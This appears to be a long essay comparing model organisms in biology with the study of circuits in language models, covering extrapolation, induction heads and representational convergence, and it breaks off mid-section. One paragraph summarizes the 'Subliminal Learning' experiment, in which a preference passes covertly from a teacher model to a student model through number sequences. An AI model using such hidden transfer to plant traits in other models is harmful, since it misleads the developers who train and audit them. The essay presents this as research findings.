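*Exemplary and Surrogate Models* (Bolker, 2009) distinguishes two roles that species play in biological research. Researchers study an exemplar to learn about the whole class it belongs to, as they use zebrafish to learn about vertebrate embryos. A surrogate stands in for one particular target that researchers can't easily study, as a rat stands in for a human patient in a drug trial.

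An exemplar has to be typical of its class, while a surrogate only has to respond to an intervention as its target would in the processes under study. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of laboratories that once tested for pregnancy with rabbits and later with the frog *Xenopus*. The animals reacted to human hormones, so they gave useful evidence of pregnancy even though frogs reproduce quite differently from people.

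Ankeny and Leonelli object that Bolker's distinction doesn't divide model organisms cleanly, because rodents are both exemplars of vertebrates and surrogates for humans. The distinction works better when applied to uses. A researcher who studies GPT-2 small to learn about transformers in general is using it as an exemplar and needs evidence that it is typical. A researcher who studies it in place of a particular commercial chatbot, whose inner workings are hidden, is using it as a surrogate. This researcher needs evidence that the same interventions would have the same effects in the chatbot, and how other transformers work matters much less.

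### Justifying each claim separately

Before asking whether a finding holds in another species, biologists have to decide what the finding would mean there. Sartori (2023), in *Model Organisms as Scientific Representations*, compares this to reading a treasure map. A reader has to learn from the legend that X marks the treasure before digging to check whether the map is right. Sartori calls the legend's equivalent a "key", a rule that turns a feature of the studied organism into a claim about another one. A simple key might scale a drug dose by body weight.

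Biologists often don't state the key that matches features of the model organism to features of its target. Sartori's example is a 2021 study by Nambyiah and Brown of how anaesthetics impair the behaviour of *C. elegans*. They presented the results as relevant to humans but gave little detail about which worm behaviours correspond to which human ones.

The choice of key can decide whether a claim is true. Cells fold their chromosomes into separate regions, and the folding affects which genes are active. In vertebrates, the main protein that forms these regions is CTCF. Sartori cites a review by Moretti and colleagues, who report that the fly's version of CTCF appears at only 28% of the boundaries between regions, and that other proteins probably matter more in flies. So it would be wrong to conclude that humans fold their chromosomes with the same main proteins as flies. A biologist could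 still claim that each species has a set of proteins that does this job, but would need evidence that the two sets have the same function.

A model organism that represents other species accurately in one respect may not do so in another. Work on fruit flies helped biologists understand how chromosomes exchange pieces in moths, cats, rabbits and several plants, but that success is no evidence that flies and humans fold their chromosomes alike. Sartori makes a similar point against the philosophers Arnon Levy and Adrian Currie, who regard model organisms as specimens of a larger class. He argues that the same fly may be a good specimen for one feature and one class but not for others.

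Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda, in *Representing with model organisms*, go further and deny that an organism is a model at all, calling it a "carrier" of models instead. They illustrate this with the Phillips-Newlyn machine, a hydraulic computer from the 1950s in which water flowing between tanks stands for money moving through an economy. The machine needs a pump, but the pump isn't part of the model, which consists only of the parts that someone has interpreted as standing for something in the economy.

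A biological example is the ABC model of flower development, which Coen and Meyerowitz proposed in 1991 after genetic work on thale cress and snapdragons. A flower has four rings of organs. Three kinds of gene activity, called A, B and C, each occur in two neighbouring rings. A alone produces sepals, A with B produces petals, B with C produces stamens, and C alone produces carpels, the parts that hold the seeds. The model leaves out the plant's roots, its ecology and nearly all of its chemistry.

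Sartori treats the whole organism as the representation, because nobody can separate the features of interest from the rest of the animal or plant. Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda agree that the features are inseparable in practice, but they think a model includes only those that biologists have picked out. The disagreement is partly about words, but Prieto and Fábregas-Tejeda's version leads to a better question. The question of whether thale cress is a good model of a rose is too vague to answer, whereas a botanist can check whether A and B together produce petals in a rose.

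GPT-2 small is a carrier in the same way. The model Wang and colleagues built from it is an account of how some heads detect a repeated name and others copy the remaining one. Another network could fit that account without otherwise resembling GPT-2 small.

### Why a head's number means nothing elsewhere

*Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research*, by the cognitive scientist Sean Trott (2025), is the clearest attempt to say what could carry over between networks. Trott starts from the "model instance", one trained network with its particular architecture, training data and starting weights. Researchers usually report a circuit as a list of attention heads in one such instance.

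In the blog post *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*, Trott imagines a paper reporting that heads 1 and 2 of layer 4 in Pythia-14M, the smallest Pythia model, are "noun phrase heads". Someone who retrained the model from a different seed (the random number that fixes the starting weights) would have no reason to expect the same two heads to be noun phrase heads.

A transformer layer runs its attention heads side by side and adds up their outputs, so their order makes no difference. If all the weights of head 1 were swapped with those of head 3 in the same layer, the network would compute exactly what it did before. Pythia-14M has six layers of four heads. The heads in each layer can be arranged in 24 ways, which gives 24⁶, or about 191 million, differently numbered versions of the same network. Nothing in training favours one version over another, and the random starting weights determine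 which head performs which function.

Circuit researchers therefore need some other way to say that two networks have the same part.

### Five ways in which circuits can correspond

Trott took his approach from neuroscience. No two brains are identical, but neuroscientists can still compare cells by their connections, their active genes or the timing of their activity. He proposes five such "axes of correspondence" for networks.

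On the first axis, function, two circuits correspond if they pass the same functional test, for example if ablating each one changes its network's behaviour in the same way. Trott thinks this is probably the only axis that a claim of sameness strictly requires, and it allows the parts to differ. *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer* (2026) also argues that requiring components to match exactly is too strict, because earlier work found networks that carried out similar algorithms with different components. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) points out that an earlier study of how circuits vary did not check whether circuits that differ in structure also differ in function.

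Development concerns when a circuit appears during training. Trott cites several studies in which specialized circuits began to form after a network had processed roughly 2 to 10 billion tokens. Two circuits with the same function seem more alike if they also appear at the same stage.

Position is where the circuit sits in the network. Layers run in a fixed order, so a layer's number carries information that a head's number doesn't. But researchers have to say whether they mean absolute or relative position, since layer 3 of 6 and layer 12 of 24 are both halfway through their networks.

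A researcher could also look for the same relation between parts in other networks. For example, an induction head depends on a previous-token head in an earlier layer, and that relation could hold even if the two heads sat in different layers in each network.

The fifth axis is configuration, or place in weight space. If each weight is a coordinate, a head's weights define a point in a high-dimensional space. A claim on this axis would be that heads with a certain function always lie in a certain region of that space. This axis is the least explored of the five. Trott suspects that some regularity exists, but knows of no study that has looked for it in induction heads.

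His axes describe what might carry over from one network to another. A claim should also specify the inputs, because a circuit may not carry over from one kind of input to another even within one network. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) tested this with variants of four tasks in three models. The researchers found a circuit for each variant separately, then checked 136 pairs of variants to see whether the circuit for one could explain the model's behaviour on the other, and often it could not. In all three models, some pairs of variants of the indirect-object task had circuits that each failed on the other's sentences. "The indirect-object circuit" may therefore be several circuits, and a claim about it should specify which sentences it covers.

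### Trott's test with previous-token heads

Trott tried out two of his axes, development and position, on about the simplest behaviour an attention head can have, attending to the token just before the current one. He used Pythia models with 14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters. Each size had nine training runs from different seeds, and he examined 16 checkpoints from each run, 576 in all. Most of the checkpoints came from the first 1,000 of 143,000 training steps.

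He gave every network sentences from ten English stories of about 1,000 words each. For each head *h* and each sentence of *n* tokens, he calculated

R_h = [A_h(2, 1) + A_h(3, 2) + … + A_h(n, n − 1)] / (n − 1)

Here A_h(i, j) is the share of head *h*'s attention from token *i* that goes to token *j*. The sum starts at the second token because the first has nothing before it. In a sentence of four tokens, a head that gave 90%, 60% and 90% of its attention to the preceding token would score 0.8. Trott then tracked the highest score among the heads of each saved network.

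The timing was very regular. The scores stayed low at first and rose sharply at around 1,000 steps, when the networks had processed about 2 billion of their 300 billion training tokens. A single curve based only on the training step accounted for 95% of the variation in the results from all sizes and seeds (R² = 0.95). The rise and fall of the scores over training had an average correlation of 0.99 between seeds of the same size and 0.95 between different sizes. In larger models, the heads appeared slightly earlier, strengthened faster and reached higher scores.

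The heads' position was less consistent than their timing. In Pythia-14M the strongest heads tended to form in layer 3 in some runs and layer 4 in others. Position also showed little consistency across model sizes, although there was some sign of a peak in the middle layers. Another way of scoring the heads gave the same pattern for timing but a different one for position, so the results on position are also less secure.

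This is good evidence that the timing holds across seeds of Pythia. It is unclear how much further it extends, because all the models learned from the same data by much the same procedure, which might explain the shared timing. EleutherAI also saved no checkpoints between steps 512 and 1,000, so researchers can't detect small differences in timing between the runs there.

Trott makes clear that he measured attention patterns and not causal function. Attention determines which token a head copies from, while other weights determine what it copies and how that affects the output. A head could attend to the previous token every time and still contribute little to the prediction. He would have had to ablate the heads to find out how much they contribute.

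Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, took that extra step for a different behaviour. They looked for heads that help a model distinguish the meanings of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". In Pythia-14M they found two heads in layer 3 whose attention to the clarifying word rose and fell roughly in line with the model's performance during training. Ablating the identified heads made the model worse at the task, so they contributed to it.

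Rivière and Trott also found that the heads in Pythia-14M were sensitive to the position of the clarifying word. In the original sentences, it always came directly before the ambiguous word, so they added sentences with a phrase like "kind of" between the two, and others in which a verb supplied the clue. The smaller model's heads performed poorly on these sentences, while some heads in Pythia-410M performed well. Calling the smaller model's heads "disambiguation heads" without qualification would overstate how generally they disambiguate words, even within that one network.

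### Objections to the framework

Trott accepts that any researchers who want to understand only one particular network need not worry about generalization, but points out that the field has usually aimed to find circuits that recur across networks.

A more serious objection is that automated tools might soon find the circuits in each new network, which would leave little to infer. Trott replies that researchers would then have a huge number of circuit descriptions and would still need terms for how the networks resemble one another. He also thinks that knowing what makes two networks alike is valuable in itself. Recent automated work is consistent with his first reply. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) presents an algorithm that estimates whether two models share an interpretation without first producing one for either, but the algorithm still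 required a definition of what counts as sharing an interpretation.

Trott largely concedes that function is enough to establish that two circuits are the same, but thinks the other axes add information. For instance, if two networks acquire the same function at different times, researchers can ask which difference between the networks explains the delay.

He also defends his choice of such simple heads in such similar networks, arguing that if researchers couldn't establish any correspondence there, they could hardly hope to do so for complicated circuits in unrelated models. That is a fair reason to begin with an easy case, but success there is little evidence that the harder cases will work too.

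Finally, most developers don't release several seeds or intermediate checkpoints. Trott agrees, and adds that existing networks are a poor sample of possible ones, because companies and researchers built most of them for their own purposes. He recommends using open models such as Pythia and OLMo 2 where they suit the question. A study of position or of relations between parts doesn't need training checkpoints.

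### Rewriting a claim about induction heads

These distinctions help to repair statements such as "Language models have induction heads, which explain in-context learning." Trott considers induction heads promising candidates for generalization because earlier studies found agreement on all of his five axes except configuration. The table splits the statement into claims that could fail separately. Their wording and limits are illustrative.

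| Claim | Scope | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Function: at least one head makes B more likely after "A B … A", and ablating all such heads removes most of the effect | All transformers with two or more layers trained to predict ordinary text; sequences of random tokens | One such network that has no head of this kind, or that keeps most of the effect without them |
| Development: these heads appear after 2 to 10 billion training tokens | All seeds and sizes of Pythia | A Pythia run in which they appear clearly earlier or later, or never |
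| Position: the strongest of them sits at a similar relative depth | All seeds and sizes of Pythia | Runs in which it sits near the start in some networks and near the end in others |
| Relation: they depend on previous-token heads in earlier layers | The same networks and sequences as for function | A head that still does the job after researchers ablate every earlier previous-token head |
| In-context learning: ablating them removes most of the model's advantage on later tokens | Large language models; ordinary text | A large model that keeps most of this advantage |

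Whether the claim about relations can be tested depends on how an induction head is defined. Some researchers define it partly as a head that works with a previous-token head, and under that definition no network could be a counterexample. The table instead identifies the heads by what they do, so whether they work together can be tested.

It also matters whether a claim is about all transformers or most of them, because one exception refutes a claim about all but hardly affects a claim about most. To test a claim about most transformers, researchers would need a reasonable sample, and they would first have to decide which transformers to count.

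The last row is the most disputed. Trott cites two 2025 papers, one by Yin and Steinhardt and one by Feucht and colleagues, as part of a debate about how directly induction heads contribute to in-context learning. Even if induction heads turned out to contribute little in large models, the other four claims could still be true.

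## Justifying the inference before testing it

Nobody can test every transformer to check a claim about all of them. Researchers who have found induction heads in some networks have to decide what to expect of the others, including networks that nobody has trained yet. Biologists make a similar decision when they generalize from flies to other animals, and philosophers have argued about what justifies biologists' expectations before they test them.

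### Specimens of a wider class

In *Model Organisms are not (Theoretical) Models*, Levy and Currie (2015) contrast a model organism, the fly, with a theoretical model, a pair of equations. During the First World War, fishing in the Adriatic nearly stopped, and the marine biologist Umberto D'Ancona found that predators then made up a larger share of the fish. The mathematician Vito Volterra explained this with two equations in which predators multiply when prey are plentiful and prey decline when predators are plentiful. Volterra knew which features his equations shared with the sea because he had built those features into them, and he could apply the equations to any two species that had the same features.

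Morgan's group caught fruit flies on window sills and treated them as specimens, that is, as members of the class they wanted to learn about. Levy and Currie call inference from specimens to their class empirical extrapolation. A neural network is more like the fly than like a set of equations, because engineers choose its architecture but don't design its circuits. Class membership alone doesn't justify the inference, however, since a specimen may not be typical of its class.

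Some of that support is what Levy and Currie call circumstantial. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley worked out how a nerve fires, using an unusually thick nerve fibre from the squid. As the nerve fires, the fibre's membrane becomes more permeable to sodium and then to potassium. Physiologists already knew that changing the concentrations of sodium and potassium had similar effects on tissue from frogs, crustaceans and other organisms. Hodgkin and Huxley therefore suggested that the basic mechanism might be the same in all of them. The rough similarity across many species made it reasonable to extend the detailed finding from the squid.

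Biologists can also appeal to shared ancestry, which Levy and Currie consider the resource that distinguishes biology from other sciences. Their example is the colossal squid, which weighs about half a ton and lives so deep that nobody has measured its metabolism. In 2010 Rui Rosa and Brad Seibel estimated its metabolism from smaller squid in the same family. They concluded that the animal needs little food and probably floats in wait for its prey instead of chasing it. This method uses the smaller squid to infer what the ancestor of the whole family was like, then uses that ancestor to infer what the colossal squid is like.

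### How a family tree supports the inference

Crocodiles and birds both have four-chambered hearts. Dinosaurs such as *Tyrannosaurus* are more closely related to birds than crocodiles are. Either the common ancestor of all three had a four-chambered heart, in which case *Tyrannosaurus* probably inherited it too, or crocodiles and birds evolved one separately.

The strength of this argument depends on how easily a line of descent loses the trait and how easily it gains it. Suppose three lines split from one ancestor at the same time, the ancestor had a 50% chance of having the trait, and living species from two of the lines have it. The figures below are invented.

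| Chance that a line loses the trait | Chance that a line without it gains it | Probability that the ancestor had it | Probability that the third species has it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1% | 99.99% | 90% |
| 50% | 1% | 99.96% | 50% |
| 10% | 50% | 76% | 81% |

In the first row, the chance that two lines both keep the trait is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, and the chance that both gain it is 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.0001, so the ancestor almost certainly had it. In the second row, the ancestor is nearly as certain to have had the trait, but lines lose it so often that the prediction about the third species is no better than a coin toss. A biologist who is sure the ancestor had the trait therefore still needs to know that it is stable.

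In the last row, the third species probably has the trait even though there is some doubt that the ancestor had it, because any line is fairly likely to acquire it. Biologists call similarity inherited from a common ancestor homology, and similarity that arises independently under the same pressures convergence. Convergence can also support a prediction, but only if the third species is under those pressures too.

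The genetic code is about the best case for an argument from ancestry. A cell reads its genes in groups of three letters, and each of the 64 possible groups stands for one of twenty amino acids or for "stop". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Experiment in Biology* explains why biologists think that nearly all species share the code, although they have determined it in relatively few. The assignment is largely arbitrary. If any group could have any of the 21 meanings, there would be 21⁶⁴ possible codes, or about 10⁸⁴, so unrelated species would be very unlikely to all arrive at the same one. The code is also hard to change, because changing the meaning of one group would alter many proteins at once and probably kill the organism. There are a few exceptions, such as the code in mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy.

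Most traits are less arbitrary and less stable than the genetic code. Levy and Currie suggest that the more basic a feature is to an organism's working or development, the less likely evolution is to have changed it, and conserved genes largely support this. They add that the argument is harder to make for bacteria, which pick up genes from unrelated bacteria. This blurs the family tree on which the argument depends.

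### What ancestry leaves out

Ankeny and Leonelli reply that accounts like this one rest on a narrow, largely statistical idea of extrapolation and focus on the organisms while neglecting what researchers do with them. In alcoholism research, for example, being related to humans did not make mice a suitable model, because mice drink little alcohol if they can have water. Researchers first had to agree on what would count as a model of addiction. Under criteria published in 1979, the animals had to drink alcohol voluntarily, drink enough to affect them, drink it for its effects rather than its taste or calories, be willing to work for it, and develop tolerance and dependence.

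Ankeny and Leonelli call what these researchers were building "plausibility". A model is plausible to the extent that other researchers accept it and it fits their existing questions, methods and knowledge. Plausibility explains why a field adopts an organism, but it doesn't show that a result from the organism is true of anything else, and Ankeny and Leonelli grant that a model can be acceptable before there is much evidence for it. Their reply is stronger on the narrower point that ancestry can't supply what Sartori calls the key, which here would be a way to tell which mouse behaviour corresponds to alcoholism.

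LaFollette and Shanks (1995), in *Two models of models in biomedical research*, challenge the inference from animals to people. They accept using animals to suggest hypotheses about people but object to using them to test those hypotheses, because a test is informative only if the animal doesn't differ from people in any way that affects the result. Animals and people can differ in such ways even when their bodies perform similar functions. Birds and mammals both oxygenate their blood, for example, but a bird uses air sacs to move air through its lungs in one direction, while a mammal uses a diaphragm to pump air in and out.

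LaFollette and Shanks also deny that close ancestry guarantees similar responses. Their main example is phenol, a poison that the body makes soluble by attaching another molecule to it. Humans attach sulphate to about 80% of it and glucuronic acid to 12%. Rats divide it more evenly, at 45% and 40%, while pigs use glucuronic acid almost exclusively. LaFollette and Shanks counted this as evidence against relying on ancestry because they took pigs to be closer relatives of humans than rats are. DNA comparisons have since shown that rats are closer, so the example now slightly supports relying on ancestry. Their comparison of rats and mice, which are close relatives by any account, holds up better. Results in the two species agreed for only 70% of the substances that researchers had tested for causing cancer.

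The philosopher Daniel Steel named the logical problem behind these examples the extrapolator's circle. To trust a result from rats, a researcher needs to know that the relevant mechanism is similar in humans. But knowing that seems to require already understanding the human mechanism, which would leave little to learn from the rat. The problem arises wherever related species might differ in ways that matter, as rats and mice do. Biologists avoid it with the genetic code because they know that species are related, and that the code is hard to change, without first working out each species' code.

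### Steel's answer and the case of aflatoxin

According to *Models and mechanisms*, a way out of the circle has to justify extrapolation even where the model and the target differ in relevant ways, and it has to work with limited information about the target. In 2008 Steel argued that comparative process tracing can do both. In this method, researchers work out the full mechanism in the animal, then compare it with the human one only at the stages where the two are likely to differ.

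His example is aflatoxin B1, a poison from moulds that grow on food crops. It readily causes liver cancer in rats, while adult mice are highly resistant. The human evidence was hard to interpret, because people who ate a lot of aflatoxin often had hepatitis B as well, and that also causes liver cancer. Researchers therefore had to decide whether people were more like rats or more like mice. The AOP-Wiki, a database of the ways in which chemicals do harm, describes a sequence that runs roughly as follows:

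1. Enzymes in the liver turn aflatoxin into a reactive form.
2. The reactive form binds to DNA.
3. The cell fails to repair the damage, or repairs it wrongly, which leaves a mutation.
4. Mutated cells grow into a tumour.

Rats and mice differ mainly between the first two steps. Both produce the reactive form of aflatoxin, but mice have an enzyme that neutralizes most of it before it reaches their DNA. Human liver cells exposed to aflatoxin in a dish neutralize the reactive form poorly, as rat cells do. Steel concluded that the rat was the better guide to humans.

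The method saves work because what happens at later stages depends on earlier ones. If people differed from rats at some early step in a way that protected them, exposure would not cause the usual DNA damage. If the damage does occur in people, either the early steps are alike or their differences don't matter for this purpose, and the researcher needn't find out which. Steel therefore recommends comparing the two species at a bottleneck, a late stage through which the whole effect has to pass.

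A 2006 drug trial shows what can happen when part of an effect comes through a different mechanism. TGN1412 was an antibody designed to activate certain immune cells by binding to a receptor called CD28. Parkkinen and Williamson (2020) recount in *Extrapolating from model organisms in pharmacology* that the outer part of this receptor is identical in humans and in the monkeys on which the drug had proved safe. Six volunteers then received one five-hundredth of the dose that had not harmed the monkeys, and all six had a violent immune reaction. The likely explanation is that a type of cell that drove the reaction carries CD28 in humans but not in monkeys, so the drug acted in humans through a second mechanism as well as the shared one that researchers had compared.

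The method also requires some access to the target. Researchers could study aflatoxin's effects in humans because people had long been eating it and laboratories could grow human cells. An intervention that nobody has tried in the target provides no such evidence. Suppose free bed nets have reduced malaria in one region, and a charity wants to know whether they would do the same in another where nobody has ever owned one. Health records there can't show whether people would sleep under the nets or use them for fishing. The charity could hand out some nets to find out, but that would be the kind of trial it had hoped to avoid.

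Even where process tracing works, it supports only the conclusion that aflatoxin can cause cancer in people, and doesn't reveal how many cases aflatoxin causes. Mice also vary more than the example suggests, since infant mice do develop tumours after exposure. *Extrapolation, Analogy, and Comparative Process Tracing* raises some doubts but judges Steel's account the best analysis of such inferences so far, which seems fair. Steel shows that the circle can be escaped, though researchers still need to know beforehand where two species are likely to differ.

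### What networks have in place of ancestors

Levy and Currie think that inference from ancestry is nearly unique to biology, and two networks trained from different random starts have no common ancestor. But they may share an architecture and a training objective and have similar training data, which together give some reason to expect an induction head in a network that nobody has examined. An architecture with at least two layers of attention makes the circuit possible. Ordinary text repeats many names and phrases, so training a network to predict the next token encourages it to copy what followed them earlier.

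This argument avoids the extrapolator's circle for the same reason that the argument from ancestry does. A researcher can find out how a network was trained without knowing anything about its circuits. But the argument shows only that some mechanism for copying would be useful, and several different mechanisms may be able to do the copying.

Organs that evolved separately to meet the same demands can still differ in how they are built. Octopuses and vertebrates evolved camera-like eyes separately, and both use a lens to focus an image on a retina. In a vertebrate, the nerve fibres run across the front of the retina and leave through a hole in it, which causes a blind spot. In an octopus, the fibres leave from the back, so there is no blind spot. The demands of seeing explain why both animals have a lens, but a biologist has to look at each animal's ancestry to explain which way round the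 retina is.

The numbering of attention heads is a similar accident, so if two networks use the same-numbered heads for the same functions throughout, one was probably copied from the other. Some networks do descend from others through fine-tuning, in which developers train an existing network further for a new purpose. The new network starts with all of the old one's weights and usually ends up close to them, so its heads are likely to keep their positions and functions.

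Distillation, which trains a "student" network to imitate the outputs of a "teacher", is a looser kind of descent. A student that starts from random weights inherits the teacher's behaviour but may produce it by a different mechanism. Some students also inherit weights. DistilBERT, a small language model from 2019, began training with every other layer of its teacher, BERT.

A 2025 experiment suggests that a model's descent can matter in unexpected ways. In *Subliminal Learning*, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues instructed a language model to love owls and had it write sequences of numbers. They then fine-tuned a second model, the student, on those numbers, and it named owls as its favourite animal far more often than before. This worked when the two models came from the same base model, or from closely matched ones, and generally failed otherwise. Every student was trained on the same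 data, so lineage must have made the difference.

A network can also have several ancestors, because developers merge networks by averaging their weights and train new models on text that other companies' models have written. This is a little like bacteria swapping genes. Biologists can reconstruct a family tree from DNA, but developers don't always disclose where a model came from.

Convergence and descent lead to different predictions. If two networks are alike because they converged, they should become less alike as their tasks and data diverge. If they are alike by descent, the similarity should depend on their lineage and include accidental features that help neither network.

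| Pair of networks | Prediction from descent alone | Prediction from convergence alone |
|---|---|---|
| A network and a version of it fine-tuned for a very different task | Alike nearly throughout, down to the numbering of heads | Alike only where both tasks make the same demands |
| Two seeds of one design, trained on the same text | No more alike than unrelated networks | The same functions in differently numbered heads |
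| Two different designs, trained on the same text | No more alike than unrelated networks | The same functions, where both designs allow them |
| Two seeds of one design, one trained on text and one on music | No more alike than unrelated networks | Alike only where text and music pose the same problem, such as predicting a repeat |

Comparing a chatbot with the base model it was fine-tuned from is a poor test of whether a circuit generalizes, because the two share a lineage and have much the same task. Finding the circuit in both would be weak evidence that unrelated networks have it.

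The table leaves out one kind of inheritance. Engineers copy designs from one another, so nearly all language models inherit their architecture, though not their weights, from the transformer of 2017. Levy and Currie allow in a note that something like inference from ancestry may work for languages and other products of culture. It could also work for traits that follow from a network's architecture alone, but most circuits also depend on what the network learned.

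### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and three colleagues at MIT made the boldest claim about convergence, which they called the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. They proposed that as networks become more capable, they converge on the same representation of the world, even if they have different architectures or learn from different kinds of data. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. On this view, pictures and sentences are both shadows of one reality, and a network that learns enough from either will recover the same underlying structure.

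A representation here is the list of numbers that a network computes for an input. The order of the numbers is arbitrary, so two networks' lists can't be compared number by number. Huh and colleagues instead compared which inputs each network represents similarly. They gave pictures to a vision model and the pictures' captions to a language model. For each picture, they found the ten others that the vision model represented most similarly, did the same for its caption in the language model, and counted how many of the ten matched. The score is the average fraction that matched, so an average of three matches would give 0.3.

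Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more closely with vision models, as the hypothesis implies. But the highest scores were only about 0.16 out of 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether this was strong agreement obscured by noise or just weak agreement. They suggested several reasons to expect convergence: fewer representations work for a network that has to do many tasks, a larger network is more likely to find a good one, and training tends to favour simple solutions.

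The results since then are mixed. In 2025 Rishi Jha and colleagues at Cornell translated one text model's representations into another's without using any text that both models had processed. The translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the real representations, where 1 means they point in the same direction. This would hardly be possible unless the two sets of representations had much the same shape. However, all of the models had learned from text, and many such models are fine-tuned from the same few base models, so convergence may not fully explain the similarity.

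Also in 2025, Liu Ziyin and Isaac Chuang proved that two simplified networks, whose layers only multiply and add, converge perfectly with each other under standard training, even when they differ in size and data. Most of the equally good solutions to the training problem are not shared in this way, so the convergence must be partly due to the training method. The proof doesn't cover the networks people use.

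Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić (2026) found that larger networks can get higher similarity scores merely because they are larger, which is a problem for testing a hypothesis about what happens as networks grow. They scrambled the pairing of inputs to see what scores would arise by chance, and corrected for that. Most of the apparent convergence in overall shape disappeared, but agreement about which inputs are close neighbours remained, even between vision and language models.

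This is reasonable evidence that capable networks come to group things in similar ways. It is much weaker evidence about circuits, because two networks can represent the same information but compute it by different steps. The hypothesis also gives little support for generalizing from GPT-2 small. If networks converge as they become more capable, the small, old ones that are easiest to study may be among the least typical, differing from one another as well as from the strongest networks.

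### Tracing an induction circuit

Steel's method can be applied to networks, and induction is a good case to try it on. Suppose researchers know how a previous-token head and an induction head in a small transformer work together to continue "A B … A" with B, and want to know whether a larger transformer does this the same way.

In this architecture, only attention moves information between positions, so any information the larger network uses from the earlier "A B" must reach the second A through the attention heads operating there. The researchers can replace the first B with another token, C, and check whether the combined output of those heads now favours C. They should also replace the first A, so that nothing repeats, and check that the effect disappears. If both checks succeed, the network is using the earlier pair to make its prediction, whatever the intermediate steps are.

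The bottleneck is all of those heads together, because others may take over when one is removed. Pharmacologists had a similar problem with the first statin, compactin, which blocks an enzyme the liver needs to make cholesterol. Parkkinen and Williamson describe how it had almost no effect on the cholesterol in rats' blood, because their livers made more of the enzyme to compensate. It later worked in dogs and monkeys. The rat experiments misled the drug's developers, and ablating one induction head in a network with backups could mislead a researcher in the same way.

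The two checks would not show that the larger network has the same circuit. The larger network could, for example, find the position of the first A, add one, and attend to that position, without using a previous-token head's record at B. Process tracing doesn't require researchers to rule this out, which is fine for the claim that an earlier "A B" makes B more likely. To show that induction heads depend on previous-token heads, they would also have to examine how the network finds B.

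With open weights, researchers can read every attention pattern in the larger network and ablate any part of it, which no biologist can do to a human patient. The extrapolator's circle is then mostly a matter of labour. A full analysis might take months, but the researchers already know from the small network what to look for, and checking one step may take an afternoon. Levy and Currie would not count this as extrapolation, because the researchers are examining the target directly. The researchers' use of the small network is closer to using animals as a source of hypotheses, which LaFollette and Shanks accept.

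Closed models bring back the circle, because an outsider who can only send text to a commercial chatbot can swap B for C and watch the answer change, but can't see or ablate the steps in between. Aflatoxin researchers had more access than this, since they could study human liver cells. The nearest substitute is an open model from the same company. Google, for instance, says it builds its open Gemma models from the same research and technology as its commercial Gemini models. How good a substitute the open model is depends on how much of their data, design and weights the two models share, which outsiders usually don't know.

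The circularity is worst for models that don't exist yet. Researchers can't trace a process in a network that has no weights, so they have to base claims about next year's models on what they expect of those models' lineage, data and training.

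## What biologists found when they checked other species

Biologists have tested many of the expectations they based on shared ancestry in other species. *E. coli*, the fruit fly and *C. elegans* have each produced some findings that hold across most animals or most of life, and others that hold for only a small share of species.

### The elephant and the butyric acid bacterium

Monod made his remark about *E. coli* and the elephant in 1954, but the Dutch microbiologist Albert Kluyver had said much the same in 1926: "From elephant to butyric acid bacterium—it is all the same." Butyric acid bacteria live without oxygen. As Lane explains in *The unseen world* (2015), Kluyver meant that all cells get their energy in fundamentally similar ways. A respiring cell passes electrons from one substance to another. An elephant's cells pass them to oxygen, while some bacteria use sulphate or nitrate.

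Kluyver's claim therefore covered an enormous range of organisms, but only the chemistry of how they use energy. Monod dropped that limit and said that anything true of *E. coli* must also be true of elephants. He and François Jacob later called this "that old axiom", without crediting Kluyver.

Findings about one strain of *E. coli* don't always hold for another. Marie Touchon and colleagues compared the genomes of different strains and counted 17,838 different genes. An average strain had 4,721, and they estimated that nearly all strains share only 1,976. The rest vary between strains because bacteria lose genes and pick up new ones from their neighbours. A finding about one of these variable genes may not hold for the whole species, let alone for other species.

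### The genetic code and its exceptions

The slogan holds for the genetic code better than for almost anything else. According to *gTranslate*, published in October 2026, more than 99% of known species of bacteria and archaea (single-celled organisms that, like bacteria, have no nucleus) use the standard code.

Biologists found the first exception to the standard genetic code in 1979, when they compared the DNA of human mitochondria with the proteins it codes for. The codon (three-letter group) UGA normally means "stop", but in these mitochondria it stands for the amino acid tryptophan. By 2015 biologists knew of 34 changes to the code, most of them in mitochondria, according to *Non-Standard Genetic Codes Define New Concepts for Protein Engineering*.

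Exceptions are likely in mitochondria because a changed codon affects few proteins there. Human mitochondrial DNA encodes only 13 proteins. *Mycoplasma capricolum*, a bacterium with a very small genome, also uses UGA for tryptophan. Its DNA contains so few Gs and Cs that it may have almost stopped using UGA before the codon changed its meaning, in which case the change would have done little damage.

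Biologists had found most of these exceptions by chance, so they couldn't tell which changes were common and which were just easy to notice. A swap between two amino acids is harder to spot than a "stop" in the middle of an essential gene. *A computational screen for alternative genetic codes in over 250,000 genomes* (Shulgina and Eddy, 2021) addressed this with a program that works out the code from DNA alone. The program lines up an organism's genes with known families of proteins and checks which amino acid those families usually have wherever a given codon appears. If UGA keeps appearing where related proteins have tryptophan, it probably codes for tryptophan.

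The program found five new changes in bacteria, all affecting codons for the amino acid arginine. They were the first known cases in bacteria of a codon switching from one amino acid to another. Biologists who found exceptions by chance had missed this type, which is rare.

Exceptions also cluster in certain groups. *Genetic Codes with No Dedicated Stop Codon* reports a search of organisms whose cells have a nucleus, which found three new codes among 24 species of ciliates (single-celled organisms covered in tiny hairs) and none among 265 other organisms. In two of the new codes, all three "stop" codons can also stand for amino acids, and their context determines whether they end a protein. Ciliates have thousands of genes, so a small genome can't be the only thing that allows a code to change.

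### Why animal genes don't work like the lac operon

Blount lists gene regulation alongside the genetic code among the discoveries that biologists made in *E. coli*, but the two differ greatly in scope. The best-known example of gene regulation is the lac operon, a set of three neighbouring genes that the bacterium switches on together when it needs to digest lactose, the sugar in milk. *Relatively slow stochastic gene-state switching in the presence of positive feedback* describes how it works:

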